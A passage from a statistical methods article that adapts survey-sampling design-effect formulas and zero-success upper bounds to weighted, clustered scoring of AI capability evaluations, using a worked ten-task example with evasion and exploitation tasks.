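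The correction also requires the success rates, which the evaluator doesn't know. If the true rate is 1%, the model fails all 12 attempts at the two evasion tasks 89% of the time. It may well fail all 12 if the true rate is higher, too. The table keeps the success rate for exploitation at 30% and varies the rate for evasion.

| True success rate on evasion | Chance that all 12 attempts fail | True standard error | True design effect |
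|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 89% | 3.6 points | 0.60 |
| 5% | 54% | 4.6 points | 0.87 |
| 10% | 28% | 5.4 points | 1.11 |
| 20% | 7% | 6.7 points | 1.42 |
| 30% | 1% | 7.4 points | 1.56 |

Twelve failures are consistent with a success rate of 10%, and at that rate the weights no longer bring any gain. An evaluator who puts the observed rate of zero into the variance formula gets a standard error of about 3.3 points, lower than in any row of the table, because the two most important tasks then add nothing to the variance, even though their data are the weakest. When a heavy task has no successes, the report needs an upper bound on its success rate instead of a standard error.

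### Spencer's formula for correlated weights

Survey statisticians have developed several replacements for Kish's formula. Spencer (2000), in *An Approximate Design Effect for Unequal Weighting When Measurements May Correlate With Selection Probabilities*, considers a sample in which unit i has a known probability P_i of selection on each draw and a weight proportional to 1/P_i. The statistician fits a straight line to the outcomes, y_i = α + βP_i + error. The design effect for the estimated total is then approximately

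(1 − R²)(1 + CV²) + (α/σ_y)² × CV²

where R² is the squared correlation between outcomes and selection probabilities, and σ_y is the standard deviation of the outcomes. If outcomes are exactly proportional to the selection probabilities, R² is 1, α is 0 and the design effect is 0, since every weighted observation gives the same estimate of the total. If R² is 0 and α is small compared with σ_y, the formula reduces to Kish's.

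Zipf and Valliant compare the two formulas on a sample of 50 American mental health organisations, drawn with probabilities proportional to their number of beds. Organisations with more beds spend more, so this is an efficient way to estimate total spending. Spencer's formula gives a design effect of 0.71, while Kish's gives 6.26, which Zipf and Valliant call "completely misleading".

Spencer's formula suits few AI evaluations. It needs selection probabilities, which hand-picked tasks don't have. Threat weights aren't inverse selection probabilities, so a P_i computed from them would have no clear meaning. The formula is also for totals, whereas evaluators usually report a rate. If a model has a success rate of one half and the weights are unrelated to its results, then α/σ_y is 1 and the formula gives 1 + 2CV², or 2.13 with the weights of the ten-task example. The extra CV² comes from sample-to-sample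 variation in the sum of the weights, which doesn't affect a score whose weights always sum to 1.

Spencer's formula could help an evaluator who samples tasks with known probabilities from a large pool, perhaps favouring those that take people longer, to estimate how many tasks in the pool the model can complete. Each task should then count as one unit, because Spencer did not design the formula for clustered data.

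### Henry and Valliant's measure for calibrated weights

Calibration adjusts the weights until the weighted sample matches known facts about the population. For example, an evaluator who knows the average human completion time for a whole pool of tasks can adjust the weights of the sampled tasks to reproduce that average. Calibrated weights may vary a lot and still improve precision, because the adjustment removes the part of the error that completion time predicts.

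Henry and Valliant (2015), in *A design effect measure for calibration weighting in single-stage samples*, extended Spencer's approach to such weights. They subtract from each outcome the part that the calibration variables predict. If what remains is unrelated to the weights, the design effect is approximately

(1 + CV²) × (variance of what remains) / (variance of the outcomes)

The full version adds terms for any correlation between the weights and the part of the outcome that the calibration variables don't explain. It requires the weights, outcomes and calibration variables for every sampled unit. It also assumes that whether a unit's data are missing doesn't depend on its outcome, which may be false when runs crash.

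To test the measures, Henry and Valliant built an artificial population of 50,000 organisations from the tax returns of American non-profits. They drew 10,000 samples at each of three sizes, favouring organisations with more assets. Before calibration, the true design effects were between 0.50 and 0.65. Kish's formula gave about 1.3, which was between 102% and 159% too high. Spencer's full formula, which keeps the correlations that the short version leaves out, was within 10% of the true values.

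Their own full measure was within 7% of the true design effect for total liabilities. For total expenses it was 8% to 25% too high, but the true design effect was only 0.02, so the error hardly mattered. The design effect was so low because they had calibrated the weights to total revenue, which has a correlation of 0.99 with expenses.

The short versions of both measures did much worse. Spencer's was 70% to 98% too high and Henry and Valliant's was 83% to 130% too high, hardly better than Kish's formula. Both short versions assume that the spread of outcomes around the regression line is unrelated to the weights. Pass/fail results tend to violate that assumption too, because their spread depends on p(1 − p), so an evaluator who uses either measure should use the full version.

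Henry and Valliant also simulated a yes/no outcome, whether a person receives Medicaid (American public health insurance). They drew simple random samples and adjusted the weights by age and ethnicity. Kish's formula was 6% to 18% too high, depending on the sample size and the benchmark, while their full measure was within 5%. The formula's error was small because the weights started out equal and the adjustment changed them little, so we can't assume it would be small for a suite in which some tasks have four times the weight of others.

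Henry and Valliant's *A Design Effect Measure for Calibration Weighting in Cluster Samples* extends the measure to clustered samples, such as repeated attempts at sampled tasks. The extended measure still requires that the clusters be selected at random and that the population totals for the calibration variables be known.

### Estimating the variance directly

An evaluator with results for every task doesn't need a formula for the design effect. For a fixed-suite claim, an unbiased estimate of the variance is

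Σ W_i² r_i(1 − r_i)/(n_i − 1)

where r_i is the observed success rate. The divisor is n_i − 1 because r_i(1 − r_i) is on average slightly smaller than p_i(1 − p_i). The estimate requires at least two attempts at each task and independent attempts within a task, but no assumption about how weights and success rates are related.

In the previous section's example, the results averaged 25% for evasion and 75% for exploitation, and the direct estimate of the standard error is 7.3 points for the weighted score of 50%. The direct estimate for the equal-task average is 5.2 points, which the formula would multiply by the square root of 1.56 to get only 6.5. This is too low because the model succeeded in every attempt at four of the lightly weighted tasks, so those tasks showed no variation.

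For a claim about the population of tasks, the evaluator can estimate the variance from the differences between tasks of the same kind. If group g has K_g equally weighted tasks and a total weight of A_g, the estimate is

Σ A_g² s_g²/K_g

where s_g² is the sample variance of the observed success rates in the group, with K_g − 1 as its divisor. This estimate includes the luck of the attempts as well as the choice of tasks. It works well with ten or twenty tasks per group. With two evasion tasks, it rests on a single difference between two observed rates, and in the example it gives 6.3 points. A population standard error should normally be larger than the fixed-suite one, so 6.3 points is almost certainly too low. The figure of 15 points in the previous section, which assumed a ρ of 0.5, is safer.

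Low success rates cause a similar problem for the fixed-suite estimate, which is right on average but almost never in a single evaluation. A task with a true success rate of 1% has no successes in six attempts 94% of the time, and its estimated variance is then zero. If one attempt succeeds, the estimated variance is 17 times too high.

Software can also give the wrong answer if the evaluator describes the data incorrectly. Zipf and Valliant calculate a design effect of 6.82 for average body mass index in an American health survey with a formula that allows for clustering, and 2.04 directly with standard survey software. They attribute the difference to the formula's assumptions, but the 2.04 leaves out clustering because their code for the direct estimate treats each person as an independent unit and doesn't identify which people came from the same area. An evaluator who wants to make a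 population claim and enters 60 attempts as 60 independent units would make the same mistake.

### Choosing a method

The choice depends mainly on whether the results are in and how the evaluator obtained the tasks.

| Situation | Method | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Planning, with expected success rates between 20% and 80% | 1 + CV² | The weights |
| Planning, with some rates near 0% or 100% | Σ W_i² p_i(1 − p_i)/n_i for several plausible sets of rates | Weights, planned attempts and guesses for each p_i |
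| Results available for a hand-picked suite | Direct estimate | Weights and results for each task, with at least two attempts per task (or two tasks per group for a population claim) |
| Tasks drawn from a pool with known unequal probabilities | Direct estimate, or Spencer's full formula for a total | Selection probabilities and outcomes |
| Weights calibrated to known facts about a pool | Direct estimate that allows for calibration, or Henry and Valliant's full measure | Weights, outcomes and calibration variables |
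| A heavy task with no successes, or no failures | A bound on its success rate | The number of valid attempts |

It is reasonable to limit the formula to success rates between 20% and 80%. If every success rate in the ten-task example were in this range, adjusting the standard error of the equal-task average by 1 + CV² would give a fixed-suite standard error within about 14% of the true one. Outside this range, the evaluator should plan for the least favourable plausible rates, which for a heavy task are those closest to 50%. Since p(1 − p) is never more than 0.25, the fixed-suite standard error with six attempts per task cannot exceed the square root of ΣW_i²/24, which is 8.1 points in the ten-task example.

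## How do the two design effects combine?

An evaluation can have unequal attempts and unequal weights at the same time. In 1987 Kish proposed multiplying the two design effects:

design effect = (1 + CV² of the weights) × [1 + (mean n − 1)ρ]

Here each observation has its own weight, and mean n is the average number of observations per cluster, or attempts per task in an AI evaluation. The European Social Survey multiplies the weighting and clustering effects in this way to plan its samples. In Great Britain, its interviewers question one person at each address, however many people live there, so people in large households need larger weights. Gabler, Haeder and Lynn (2006), in *Design Effects for Multiple Design Samples*, predicted a weighting effect of 1.22 and a clustering effect of 1.20. The product is 1.46, so the survey needs about 2,200 interviews there to match the 1,500 independent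 interviews it aims for in each country.

Park and Lee (2004) report in *Design effects for the weighted mean and total estimators under complex survey sampling* that Kish derived the product formula by applying the two corrections one after the other, and that he warned the treatment might be "incomplete and imperfect". Kalton and colleagues see little theoretical justification for multiplying the two design effects and recommend it only when the weights are random or nearly so. Evaluators choose threat-relevance weights deliberately, so they need to know when multiplying is safe.

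### The 1999 proof

Gabler, Haeder and Lahiri (1999) derived the exact result in *A model based justification of Kish’s formula for design effects*. They used the same assumptions as the formula for the pooled rate, namely that every observation has variance σ², observations in the same cluster have covariance ρσ², and observations in different clusters have zero covariance. They also gave each observation a fixed weight.

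For an AI evaluation, let w_j be the weight of attempt j and T_i the total weight of all the attempts at task i. The score is Σw_j y_j / Σw_j, where y_j is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The variance of the numerator has two parts:

- The attempts' own variances add up to σ²Σw_j².
- Each pair of attempts at the same task adds ρσ² times the product of their weights. If we count each pair in both orders, these products add up to T_i² minus the sum of the squared weights at that task.

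The variance of the numerator is therefore σ²[Σw_j² + ρ(ΣT_i² − Σw_j²)]. Dividing by (Σw_j)² gives the variance of the score, and dividing that by σ²/N gives

design effect = [NΣw_j² / (Σw_j)²] × [1 + (b* − 1)ρ], where b* = ΣT_i² / Σw_j²

The first factor is 1 + CV² of the attempts' weights, as in Kish's formula. The combined formula differs from Kish's only in using b* instead of the average number of attempts.

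Gabler and colleagues then proved that b* is at most a weighted average of the cluster sizes. When all clusters have the same size, that average equals their common size, so Kish's formula gives an upper bound on the design effect. The true value can be lower because people in the same cluster may have different weights. If one person in a village has most of the village's weight, the village behaves like a smaller cluster.

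### The formula for tasks

In a weighted average of task success rates, task i has a weight of W_i, which its n_i attempts share equally. Each attempt therefore has a weight of W_i/n_i, and the attempts at task i have a total weight of W_i. Substituting these into the 1999 result gives

attempt-level weighting effect = NΣ(W_i²/n_i)

b* = ΣW_i² / Σ(W_i²/n_i)

and multiplying out the two factors gives

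design effect = NΣW_i²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n_i]

Because all attempts at a task have the same weight, b* equals its upper bound. Lynn and Gabler (2005) proved this in *Approximations to b∗ in the Prediction of Design Effects Due to Clustering* for surveys in which weights differ between clusters but not within them. The quantity b* is then a harmonic mean of the numbers of attempts per task, weighted by the squared task weights.

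The combined formula includes the earlier ones as special cases. If every W_i is 1/K, b* is the ordinary harmonic mean, and the formula gives the design effect of the equal-task average. If W_i is n_i/N, all attempts have the same weight, b* is n′, and the formula gives the design effect of the pooled rate.

If every task has n attempts, b* is n whatever the weights, and the formula becomes

KΣW_i² × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

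Under the model, the combined design effect here is exactly the product of the Kish weighting effect for tasks and the clustering effect. With six attempts at each of the ten tasks and the two evasion tasks weighted 0.25 each, the design effect is 1.5625 × 3.5 = 5.47, so the 60 attempts are equivalent to 11.0 independent ones. Kalton and colleagues multiply the two effects in the same situation. They plan a survey with 17 households in every cluster and disproportionately many interviews in small provinces. The weighting effect is 1.22 and the clustering effect is 1.80, so they get a design effect of 2.20.

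### Which tasks have the few attempts?

When tasks have unequal numbers of attempts, the design effect depends on which tasks have the large weights. The table uses the same weights and a ρ of 0.5. In the last three rows, five tasks have ten attempts and five have two. The standard errors assume an average success rate of one half, and the fixed-suite ones also assume that p_i(1 − p_i) is unrelated to the weights and attempts.

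| Attempts at the two heavy tasks | Attempt-level weighting effect | b* | Design effect | Effective sample size | Standard error, population claim | Standard error, fixed-suite claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 6 (all tasks have 6) | 1.56 | 6.00 | 5.47 | 11.0 | 15.1 points | 5.7 points |
| 10 and 10 | 1.41 | 6.67 | 5.39 | 11.1 | 15.0 points | 5.4 points |
| 10 and 2 | 2.81 | 3.33 | 6.09 | 9.8 | 15.9 points | 7.7 points |
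| 2 and 2 | 4.22 | 2.22 | 6.80 | 8.8 | 16.8 points | 9.4 points |

Calculated separately, the design effects are 1.5625 for the weights and 3.9 for the unequal attempts. Their product is 6.09 in each of the last three rows, because neither effect depends on how the weights and attempts are paired. This product equals the combined effect when one heavy task has ten attempts and the other has two, but it is 10% too low when both have two and 13% too high when both have ten.

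The error of this product has a simple form:

true design effect − product = N(1 − ρ)K × cov(W_i², 1/n_i)

where cov is the covariance across tasks. If the weights were assigned to tasks at random, this covariance would be zero on average, so 6.09 is the average design effect over all possible pairings. In a real suite, the pairing is unlikely to be random. If the most threat-relevant tasks are long and complicated, they may crash more often or hit a cost limit sooner. The heavy tasks then have the fewest attempts, and the product is too optimistic.

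The score is slightly more precise when both heavily weighted tasks have ten attempts than when every task has six. Unequal attempts can therefore improve precision, because extra attempts help more on tasks with more weight.

For population claims, how attempts are paired with weights matters less when ρ is high, because the pairing affects only the chance variation between attempts at the same task. At a ρ of 0.77, the 60 attempts are equivalent to 8.0 independent ones if the heavily weighted tasks have ten attempts each, and to 7.3 if they have two. At a ρ of 0.05, which is typical of household surveys, the figures are 33.2 and 13.4.

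The pairing has its full effect on a fixed-suite claim, raising the standard error from 5.4 to 9.4 points and tripling the variance. An evaluator who wants to describe only these ten tasks should therefore first check how many attempts the most heavily weighted ones received.

### Kish's formula with the average number of attempts

Kish's original formula uses the average number of attempts, which is 6 in every version of the example. For the pooled rate, it reduces to the shortcut that gives 3.5 instead of 4.83. For the equal-task average, the attempt-level weighting effect is 1.8 and b* is only 3.33, but the formula still uses 6, so it gives 1.8 × 3.5 = 6.3 instead of 3.9. The formula therefore understates the uncertainty of the pooled rate and overstates that of the equal-task average.

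The upper bound that Gabler and colleagues proved is not guaranteed to hold with the plain average cluster size, because it uses a weighted average, b*, which can be larger. Lynn and Gabler give a condition that determines the direction of the error. For tasks, b* is larger than the average n when n_i and W_i²/n_i have a positive covariance, and smaller when the covariance is negative. The two are equal if the weights are proportional to the square root of the number of attempts. When attempts vary across tasks, pooling makes the weights rise faster than that, so b* is larger than the average n. Equal weights don't rise with the number of attempts, so b* is smaller.

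In surveys whose weights vary only between clusters, b* falls below the average only if small clusters have large weights. Lynn and Gabler did not find that pattern in any country in the first round of the European Social Survey. The pattern always occurs in an equal-task average with unequal attempts, because each attempt counts for more when its task has fewer attempts. Experience from surveys is therefore a poor guide to the direction of the error in an AI evaluation.

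Using the average cluster size instead of b* can also distort an estimate of ρ. To plan a new survey, Kalton and colleagues estimate ρ from an old one by dividing its overall design effect by its weighting effect, subtracting 1, and dividing the result by the average cluster size minus 1. In the threat-weighted example, the true ρ is 0.5. If the heavy tasks have two attempts each, this method gives (6.80/4.22 − 1)/5 ≈ 0.12. If they have ten each, it gives 0.57. Using b* gives 0.5 in both cases.

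### Counting the same inequality twice

The design effect of 3.9 for the equal-task average equals 1.8 × 2.17, so it already includes the effect of the attempts' unequal weights. An evaluator who multiplies it by 1.8 again gets a design effect of 7.0 and an effective sample size of 8.5 instead of 15.4.

This mistake is easy to make with survey software. The function deffK in the R package PracTools, which Zipf and Valliant describe, needs only a list of weights. For the threat weights, it returns 1.56 if the list has one row per task, and between 1.41 and 4.22, depending on the pairing, if it has one row per attempt. Both calculations are correct, but the attempt-level weighting effect should be multiplied by 1 + (b* − 1)ρ, and the task-level effect by the design effect of the equal-task average. The second product is exact only if squared weights and 1/n_i are uncorrelated. Multiplying the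 attempt-level 4.22 by 3.9 would give 16.5, more than twice the true value of 6.80. The combined formula avoids the problem because it uses each task's weight and number of attempts only once.

Double counting can also change the score itself. Suppose an evaluator makes 16 attempts at each of two heavy tasks and 4 at each of eight light ones, for a total of 64. The pooled rate then gives each heavy task 25% of the weight, as intended. If the evaluator also multiplies each attempt by its task's weight, the two heavy tasks together get 80% of the weight instead of 50%. Dividing each task's weight by its number of attempts prevents this.

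### Approximations to b*

Survey planners often can't calculate b*, because they don't yet know who will respond or what weights those people will need. Lynn and Gabler suggest an approximation that requires only a guess at how much the cluster sizes and weights will vary:

b* ≈ (mean n) × (1 + CV² of the cluster sizes) / (1 + CV² of the observations' weights)

They tested it on 15 countries in the European Social Survey. In Norway, where cluster sizes varied greatly, the average cluster size was 18.7 and b* was 44.1, while the approximation gave 43.3. In five countries where nearly all of the variation in weights came from interviewing one person per address, the approximation's error was, on average, about half that of the average cluster size.

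The approximation assumes that every cluster has the same mix of weights. Tasks violate this assumption because all attempts at a task have the same weight, which may differ from one task to another. Germany's sample had the same structure, since the survey interviewed East Germans at a higher rate and each cluster lay entirely in the east or the west. There b* was 18.9, and the approximation, at 17.4, was further off than the plain average of 18.1. The approximation's error changes the clustering effect by only 0.03 at the survey's default ρ of 0.02, but would change it by 0.7 at a ρ of 0.5.

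The table compares the methods on the ten-task example.

| Score | Exact design effect | With the average n | With Lynn and Gabler's approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled rate, unequal attempts | 4.83 | 3.50 | 4.83 |
| Equal-task average, unequal attempts | 3.90 | 6.30 | 5.23 |
| Threat weights, six attempts at every task | 5.47 | 5.47 | 3.78 |
| Threat weights, heavy tasks with 10 attempts | 5.39 | 4.92 | 5.04 |
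| Threat weights, heavy tasks with 2 attempts | 6.80 | 14.77 | 6.44 |

The approximation is fairly accurate in the last two rows, but partly by luck. It treats each task's weight as proportional to its number of attempts when it estimates the variance from the choice of tasks. In the unequal design, the sum of squares of those proportional weights is 0.144, close to the true 0.156. With six attempts at every task, the sum is only 0.1, so the approximation misses most of the effect of the threat weights.

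Evaluators rarely need either shortcut, because they choose the weights and the planned attempts themselves. When planning, they are mainly uncertain about how many runs will crash, so the combined formula requires the expected value of 1/n_i, which is larger than 1 divided by the expected n_i. If each of six planned attempts has a 20% chance of crashing at random, the expected number of valid attempts is 4.8, but the expected value of 1/n_i is 0.220 rather than 1/4.8 = 0.208 (ignoring the tiny chance that all six crash). The standard error of the threat-weighted score would rise from 15.1 to about 15.4 points.

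### Groups of tasks that behave differently

The 1999 model has one ρ and one variance for the whole suite. Gabler, Haeder and Lynn relaxed the first assumption for countries that used different sampling methods in different areas. For groups of tasks, their result is

design effect = Σ A_g² × (N/N_g) × D_g

where A_g is the group's share of the total weight, N_g is its number of attempts and D_g is the design effect within the group. This is not an average of the groups' design effects. In Germany the two parts of the country had predicted design effects of 1.39 and 1.35, but the combined figure was 1.51, because the larger part had too few interviews for its share of the population.

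In the ten-task example with six attempts per task, evasion has half of the weight but only 12 of the 60 attempts. The formula therefore multiplies evasion's design effect by 0.25 × 5 = 1.25 and exploitation's by 0.25 × 1.25 = 0.31. If ρ is 0.5 in both groups, the combined design effect is again 5.47. It is 3.75 if ρ is 0.2 for evasion and 0.6 for exploitation, and 5.63 if these values are swapped, so the correlation for the more heavily weighted evasion tasks matters much more.

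The survey statisticians Chen and Rust extended the 1999 model further in 2017, according to Zipf and Valliant. Their version also multiplies each group's term by σ_g²/σ², the variance of an observation in that group relative to the overall variance. This helps with pass/fail tasks, whose variance depends on the success rate. Suppose that the average success rate is 10% for evasion and 50% for exploitation, with a ρ of 0.5 within each group. The weighted average is 30%, so σ² is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, and the variances within the groups are 0.09 and 0.25. The design effect is then

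1.25 × (0.09/0.21) × 3.5 + 0.3125 × (0.25/0.21) × 3.5 = 3.18

If the success rates are reversed, it is 5.68. The plain product gives 5.47 in both cases.

The extra detail helps only if the evaluator can estimate a separate ρ for each group. Zipf and Valliant's figure of 6.82 for body mass index comes from applying Chen and Rust's formula to the health survey's 15 strata (groups of areas sampled separately). The formula gave only 0.73 for height, with almost the same people and weights. For body mass index, two strata had estimated correlations of 0.105 and 0.080 and clustering effects of about 12, while the other strata had clustering effects of at most 3.2. Zipf and Valliant attribute the high overall figure largely to those two strata. Each stratum had at least 400 people, whereas an evaluator with two evasion tasks has almost no information about the correlation within that group and should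 try several plausible values instead of estimating it.

### Where the model falls short

Park and Lee point out that the product formula is valid only if the weights are uncorrelated with the outcomes. When the threat weights are fixed, such a correlation is a problem only if it makes the variance of heavily weighted tasks differ from that of lightly weighted ones. The same is true for 1 + CV² alone. Chen and Rust's version can allow for this difference in variance.

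Park and Lee also object that the 1999 model treats the weights as fixed, so it cannot show when a total has a much larger design effect than a share. In data from an American health survey, the design effect was 1.75 for the estimated share of adults without diabetes but 393 for the estimated number of such adults. This difference could matter to an evaluator estimating how many tasks in a large pool a model could complete.

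Survey statisticians can often check the variance from a statistical model against the variance that their sampling plan implies. *Considering interviewer and design effects when planning sample sizes* notes that the two generally differ. An evaluator with hand-picked tasks has no sampling plan, so a standard error for the population of tasks depends entirely on the model's assumptions.

The assumption that attempts at different tasks are uncorrelated deserves particular attention. If one grading model scores every task and is too lenient, for example, it raises many scores together. The same paper extends the 1999 model to a similar problem in surveys, in which answers recorded by the same interviewer resemble each other. For AI tasks, a correlation of γ between attempts at different tasks adds

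Nγ(1 − ΣW_i²)

to the design effect. With a γ of only 0.02 and six attempts at every task, the design effect of the threat-weighted score rises from 5.47 to 6.48, and its standard error from 15.1 to 16.4 points. Neither more attempts nor more tasks would remove this part of the error, because it affects all of them at once.

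## What upper bound follows when no attempt succeeds?

Suppose the model fails all 60 attempts in the ten-task example, and the evaluator wants to claim that it lacks the capability. Every observed success rate is zero, so the estimated variance is zero, and the usual report would give a score of 0% with a standard error of 0. The estimated design effect would be zero divided by zero. The results also can't be used to estimate ρ, because failing every attempt is consistent with any correlation.

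*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) reports that some 95% intervals based on the normal distribution had zero width on a tool-use benchmark of 20 questions. This always happens when a model gets every question wrong or every question right. The bootstrap, which resamples the observed results, has the same defect, since resampling a list of failures gives only failures.

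The evaluator needs an upper bound instead: the highest true score at which the chance of seeing no success is still at least 5%. For N independent attempts with the same success rate p, that chance is (1 − p)^N. Setting it equal to 0.05 gives

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ 3/N

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is −2.996, or about −3. The bound is 4.9% for 60 attempts. Kaur calculates a bound of 0.57% for the 520 prompts of the safety benchmark AdvBench.

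For a fixed suite, 4.9% is also the exact upper bound on the pooled rate, even if the tasks differ in difficulty, but it does not bound a threat-weighted score. If two evasion tasks carry half of the weight and had two attempts each, only four of the 60 failures are direct evidence about that half of the score.

### Replacing N with the effective sample size

A common shortcut is to put the effective sample size into the same formula. For malaria trials in which no infection returns, *Some considerations in the design and interpretation of antimalarial drug trials* similarly recommends the exact binomial interval with an effective number of patients in place of N, to adjust for patients who left the trial early. In these trials, the effective number is just the number of patients still under observation, so nobody has to estimate a variance.

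For weighted tasks, Kaur calls the use of an effective sample size in a binomial likelihood a "first-order heuristic", because the design effect is a ratio of variances. The upper bound depends instead on the probability that every attempt fails, which can differ between two designs with the same variance.

Kaur recommends reporting the exact interval for the actual number of attempts, together with an interval from a method that models the correlation. Two such methods are the beta-binomial model and generalised estimating equations, which estimate the correlation from the residuals (the differences between observed and predicted results). When no attempt succeeds, the estimating equations can't estimate the correlation because every residual is zero. The beta-binomial model then works only if the evaluator supplies the correlation ρ or a prior distribution for it.

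### The exact bound for a fixed suite

For a claim about the ten tested tasks, the evaluator can avoid the shortcut and calculate the worst case directly. The score is ΣW_i p_i, and the chance that every attempt fails is the product of (1 − p_i)^n_i. The bound is therefore the solution to

maximise ΣW_i p_i, subject to Π(1 − p_i)^n_i ≥ 0.05

This maximum is the smallest number for which any higher true score would make the chance of no success less than 5%, no matter how the success rates were spread over the tasks.

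To find the maximum, take logarithms of the constraint, which becomes Σn_i ln(1 − p_i) ≥ −2.996. Raising p_i by a small amount adds W_i times that amount to the score and uses up n_i/(1 − p_i) times that amount of the 2.996. In the worst case, every task with a success rate above zero must give the same return, which we can call λ:

W_i(1 − p_i)/n_i = λ, so p_i = 1 − λ/(W_i/n_i)

A task whose weight per attempt, W_i/n_i, is no greater than λ has a success rate of zero in the worst case. The worst case therefore puts all of the model's hidden ability into the tasks with the most weight per attempt, where failures are the weakest evidence. If S is the set of those tasks, the constraint fixes λ, and the bound is

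Σ_S W_i − λ Σ_S n_i

The evaluator can start with the task that has the largest weight per attempt and add others in descending order until the next task's weight per attempt is below λ.

When both evasion tasks have two attempts, each of those attempts has a weight of 0.25/2 = 0.125, four times that of an attempt at any other task, and S contains only these two tasks. If their success rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/4) = 52.7%, all four attempts fail with 5% probability. The two tasks have a combined weight of 0.5, so the upper bound on the score is half of that rate, 26.4%. The model could succeed at evasion more than half of the time and still fail all 60 attempts in one evaluation out of 20.

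The shortcut gives a lower figure, 19.0%. It sets ρ to 0 for a fixed suite, with an attempt-level weighting effect of 4.22 and an effective sample size of 14.2. A model that succeeds 38% of the time on each evasion task and never on the other tasks has a true score of 19%, but it would fail every attempt 15% of the time. The 95% bound therefore has a confidence level of 85% for that model.

If both evasion tasks have ten attempts, their weight per attempt falls to 0.025. The five exploitation tasks with two attempts each then have the largest weight per attempt, 0.031. In the worst case, the success rate is 22% on those five tasks and 2.5% on the evasion tasks, which gives an upper bound of 8.1%. The table compares the methods for every pairing of weights and attempts in the example.

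| Attempts at the two heavy tasks | Largest weight per attempt | Exact bound | Effective-sample-size shortcut | 2.996 × largest weight per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 6 (all tasks have 6) | 0.042 | 11.0% | 7.5% | 12.5% |
| 10 and 10 | 0.031 | 8.1% | 6.8% | 9.4% |
| 10 and 2 | 0.125 | 19.4% | 13.1% | 37.4% |
| 2 and 2 | 0.125 | 26.4% | 19.0% | 37.4% |

The last column uses a quick rule that never gives too low a bound. Since −ln(1 − p) is at least p, the constraint implies that Σn_i p_i cannot exceed 2.996. The score is the sum of each task's n_i p_i times its weight per attempt, so it cannot exceed 2.996 times the largest weight per attempt. The rule's bound is close to the exact one when the decisive tasks have many attempts between them, but well above it when they have only two.

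One divided by the effective sample size is ΣW_i × (W_i/n_i), the average weight per attempt with each task counted by its weight. The shortcut is roughly three times this average, while the worst case depends on the maximum weight per attempt. The two bounds agree when every attempt carries the same weight, as in the pooled rate. They can differ even for the equal-task average. With ten attempts at each of five tasks and two at each of the others, the exact bound is 12.9% and the shortcut gives 8.6%.

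The shortcut can also give a bound that is too high when the result depends on very few attempts. With two equally weighted tasks, one attempted once and the other 1,000 times, the exact bound is 47.5% and the shortcut gives 53%. An evaluator can't know which way the shortcut errs without doing the exact calculation, which takes a few lines in a spreadsheet.

A task with no valid attempts has an unlimited weight per attempt. The worst case can set its success rate to 100% without making the observed results less likely, so the bound includes the task's whole weight. If every run at one evasion task with a weight of 25% crashed, the bound could not fall below 25%, however often the model failed the other nine tasks.

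### The same problem in cancer statistics

Epidemiologists face this problem when they compare cancer rates between populations of different ages. They calculate a rate for each age group, then average the rates, weighting each by the group's share of a standard population. An age group corresponds to a task, its person-years to the task's attempts, and its share of the standard population to the task's weight. Some age groups have few people and no cases.

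Fay and Feuer (1997), in *Confidence Intervals for Directly Standardized Rates*, derived an interval for such averages from the gamma distribution. They treat the number of cases in each group as a Poisson variable, which is a good approximation to the binomial when the rate is low. Write w_i for the weight per person-year (here W_i/n_i), x_i for the number of cases, y for the weighted rate Σw_i x_i, v for its estimated variance Σw_i² x_i, and w_M for the largest w_i. The upper limit is the chosen percentile of a gamma distribution with

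mean y + w_M and variance v + w_M²

The added terms represent one more case in the group where it would raise the rate the most. When there are no cases, y and v are zero and the gamma distribution becomes an exponential distribution with mean w_M. Its 95th percentile is 2.996 × w_M, the same as the quick rule above. The two-sided 95% interval that Fay and Feuer use has an upper limit of 3.69 × w_M.

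The gamma interval stays usable with zero counts, unlike some of its competitors. An earlier method by Dobson and colleagues divides by the total number of cases, so it is undefined when that number is zero. Swift's method switches to a special rule, multiplying the sum of all the weights by 3.69. This is like adding up separate bounds for each task, which assumes bad luck on every task at once. When the heavy tasks have two attempts each, adding exact binomial bounds for each task would give 61% instead of 26.4%.

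Fay and Feuer give an example in which one group with no cases matters even though the total count is large. Between 1950 and 1964, Michigan recorded 740 babies with Down's syndrome among fifth or later children. Only 327 of all births in this category were to mothers under 20, and none of those babies had the condition. Because young mothers are common among all births but rare in this category, each of the 327 births had more than 30 times the weight of a birth in any other age group. The age-adjusted rate was 75.5 per 100,000. A single case among the youngest mothers would have raised it to 110.2.

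The upper limits of the two older intervals were about 84 and 85 per 100,000, while the gamma interval's was 188. Fay and Feuer then simulated the same population, giving mothers under 20 a plausible rate of 42.5 per 100,000. The older limits fell below the true value in 16% and 20% of simulations, instead of the intended 2.5%. The gamma limit never did, so it was very conservative in this case.

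They also simulated 500 settings with 18 age groups and about ten expected cases in total. The gamma intervals were conservative throughout and on average only 10% to 12% longer than the others. When they replaced the largest weight with the average weight of the observed cases, the intervals became too short as the weights grew more unequal. The effective-sample-size shortcut fails for much the same reason.

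Later researchers looked for shorter intervals. Tiwari, Clegg and Zou, in *Efficient interval estimation for age-adjusted cancer rates*, modified the gamma interval and found their version more efficient in simulations. Krishnamoorthy, Lee and Zhang (2014), in *Closed-form fiducial confidence intervals for some functions of independent binomial parameters*, approximate intervals for weighted sums of proportions using only percentiles of beta distributions. Such methods are most useful once some attempts have succeeded, because the exact calculation is then harder. With no successes, the exact bound is easy to compute, and an evaluator who reports any smaller value loses the 95% guarantee.

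### Survey software can drop the design effect

The standard survey interval for rare outcomes in clustered samples comes from Graubard and Korn (1998), *Confidence intervals for proportions with small expected number of positive counts*. It puts an effective sample size into the exact binomial interval. The effective sample size is p(1 − p) divided by the estimated variance of p, and is reduced further when the sample has few clusters. In their simulations, this interval had better coverage than intervals based on the normal or Poisson distributions.

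With no positive results, this is again zero divided by zero. *kg nchs* (Ward, 2019) describes a command for the statistics program Stata that calculates the interval under the rules of the US National Center for Health Statistics. When the estimate is zero, the command sets the effective sample size equal to the actual one, which treats the design effect as 1.

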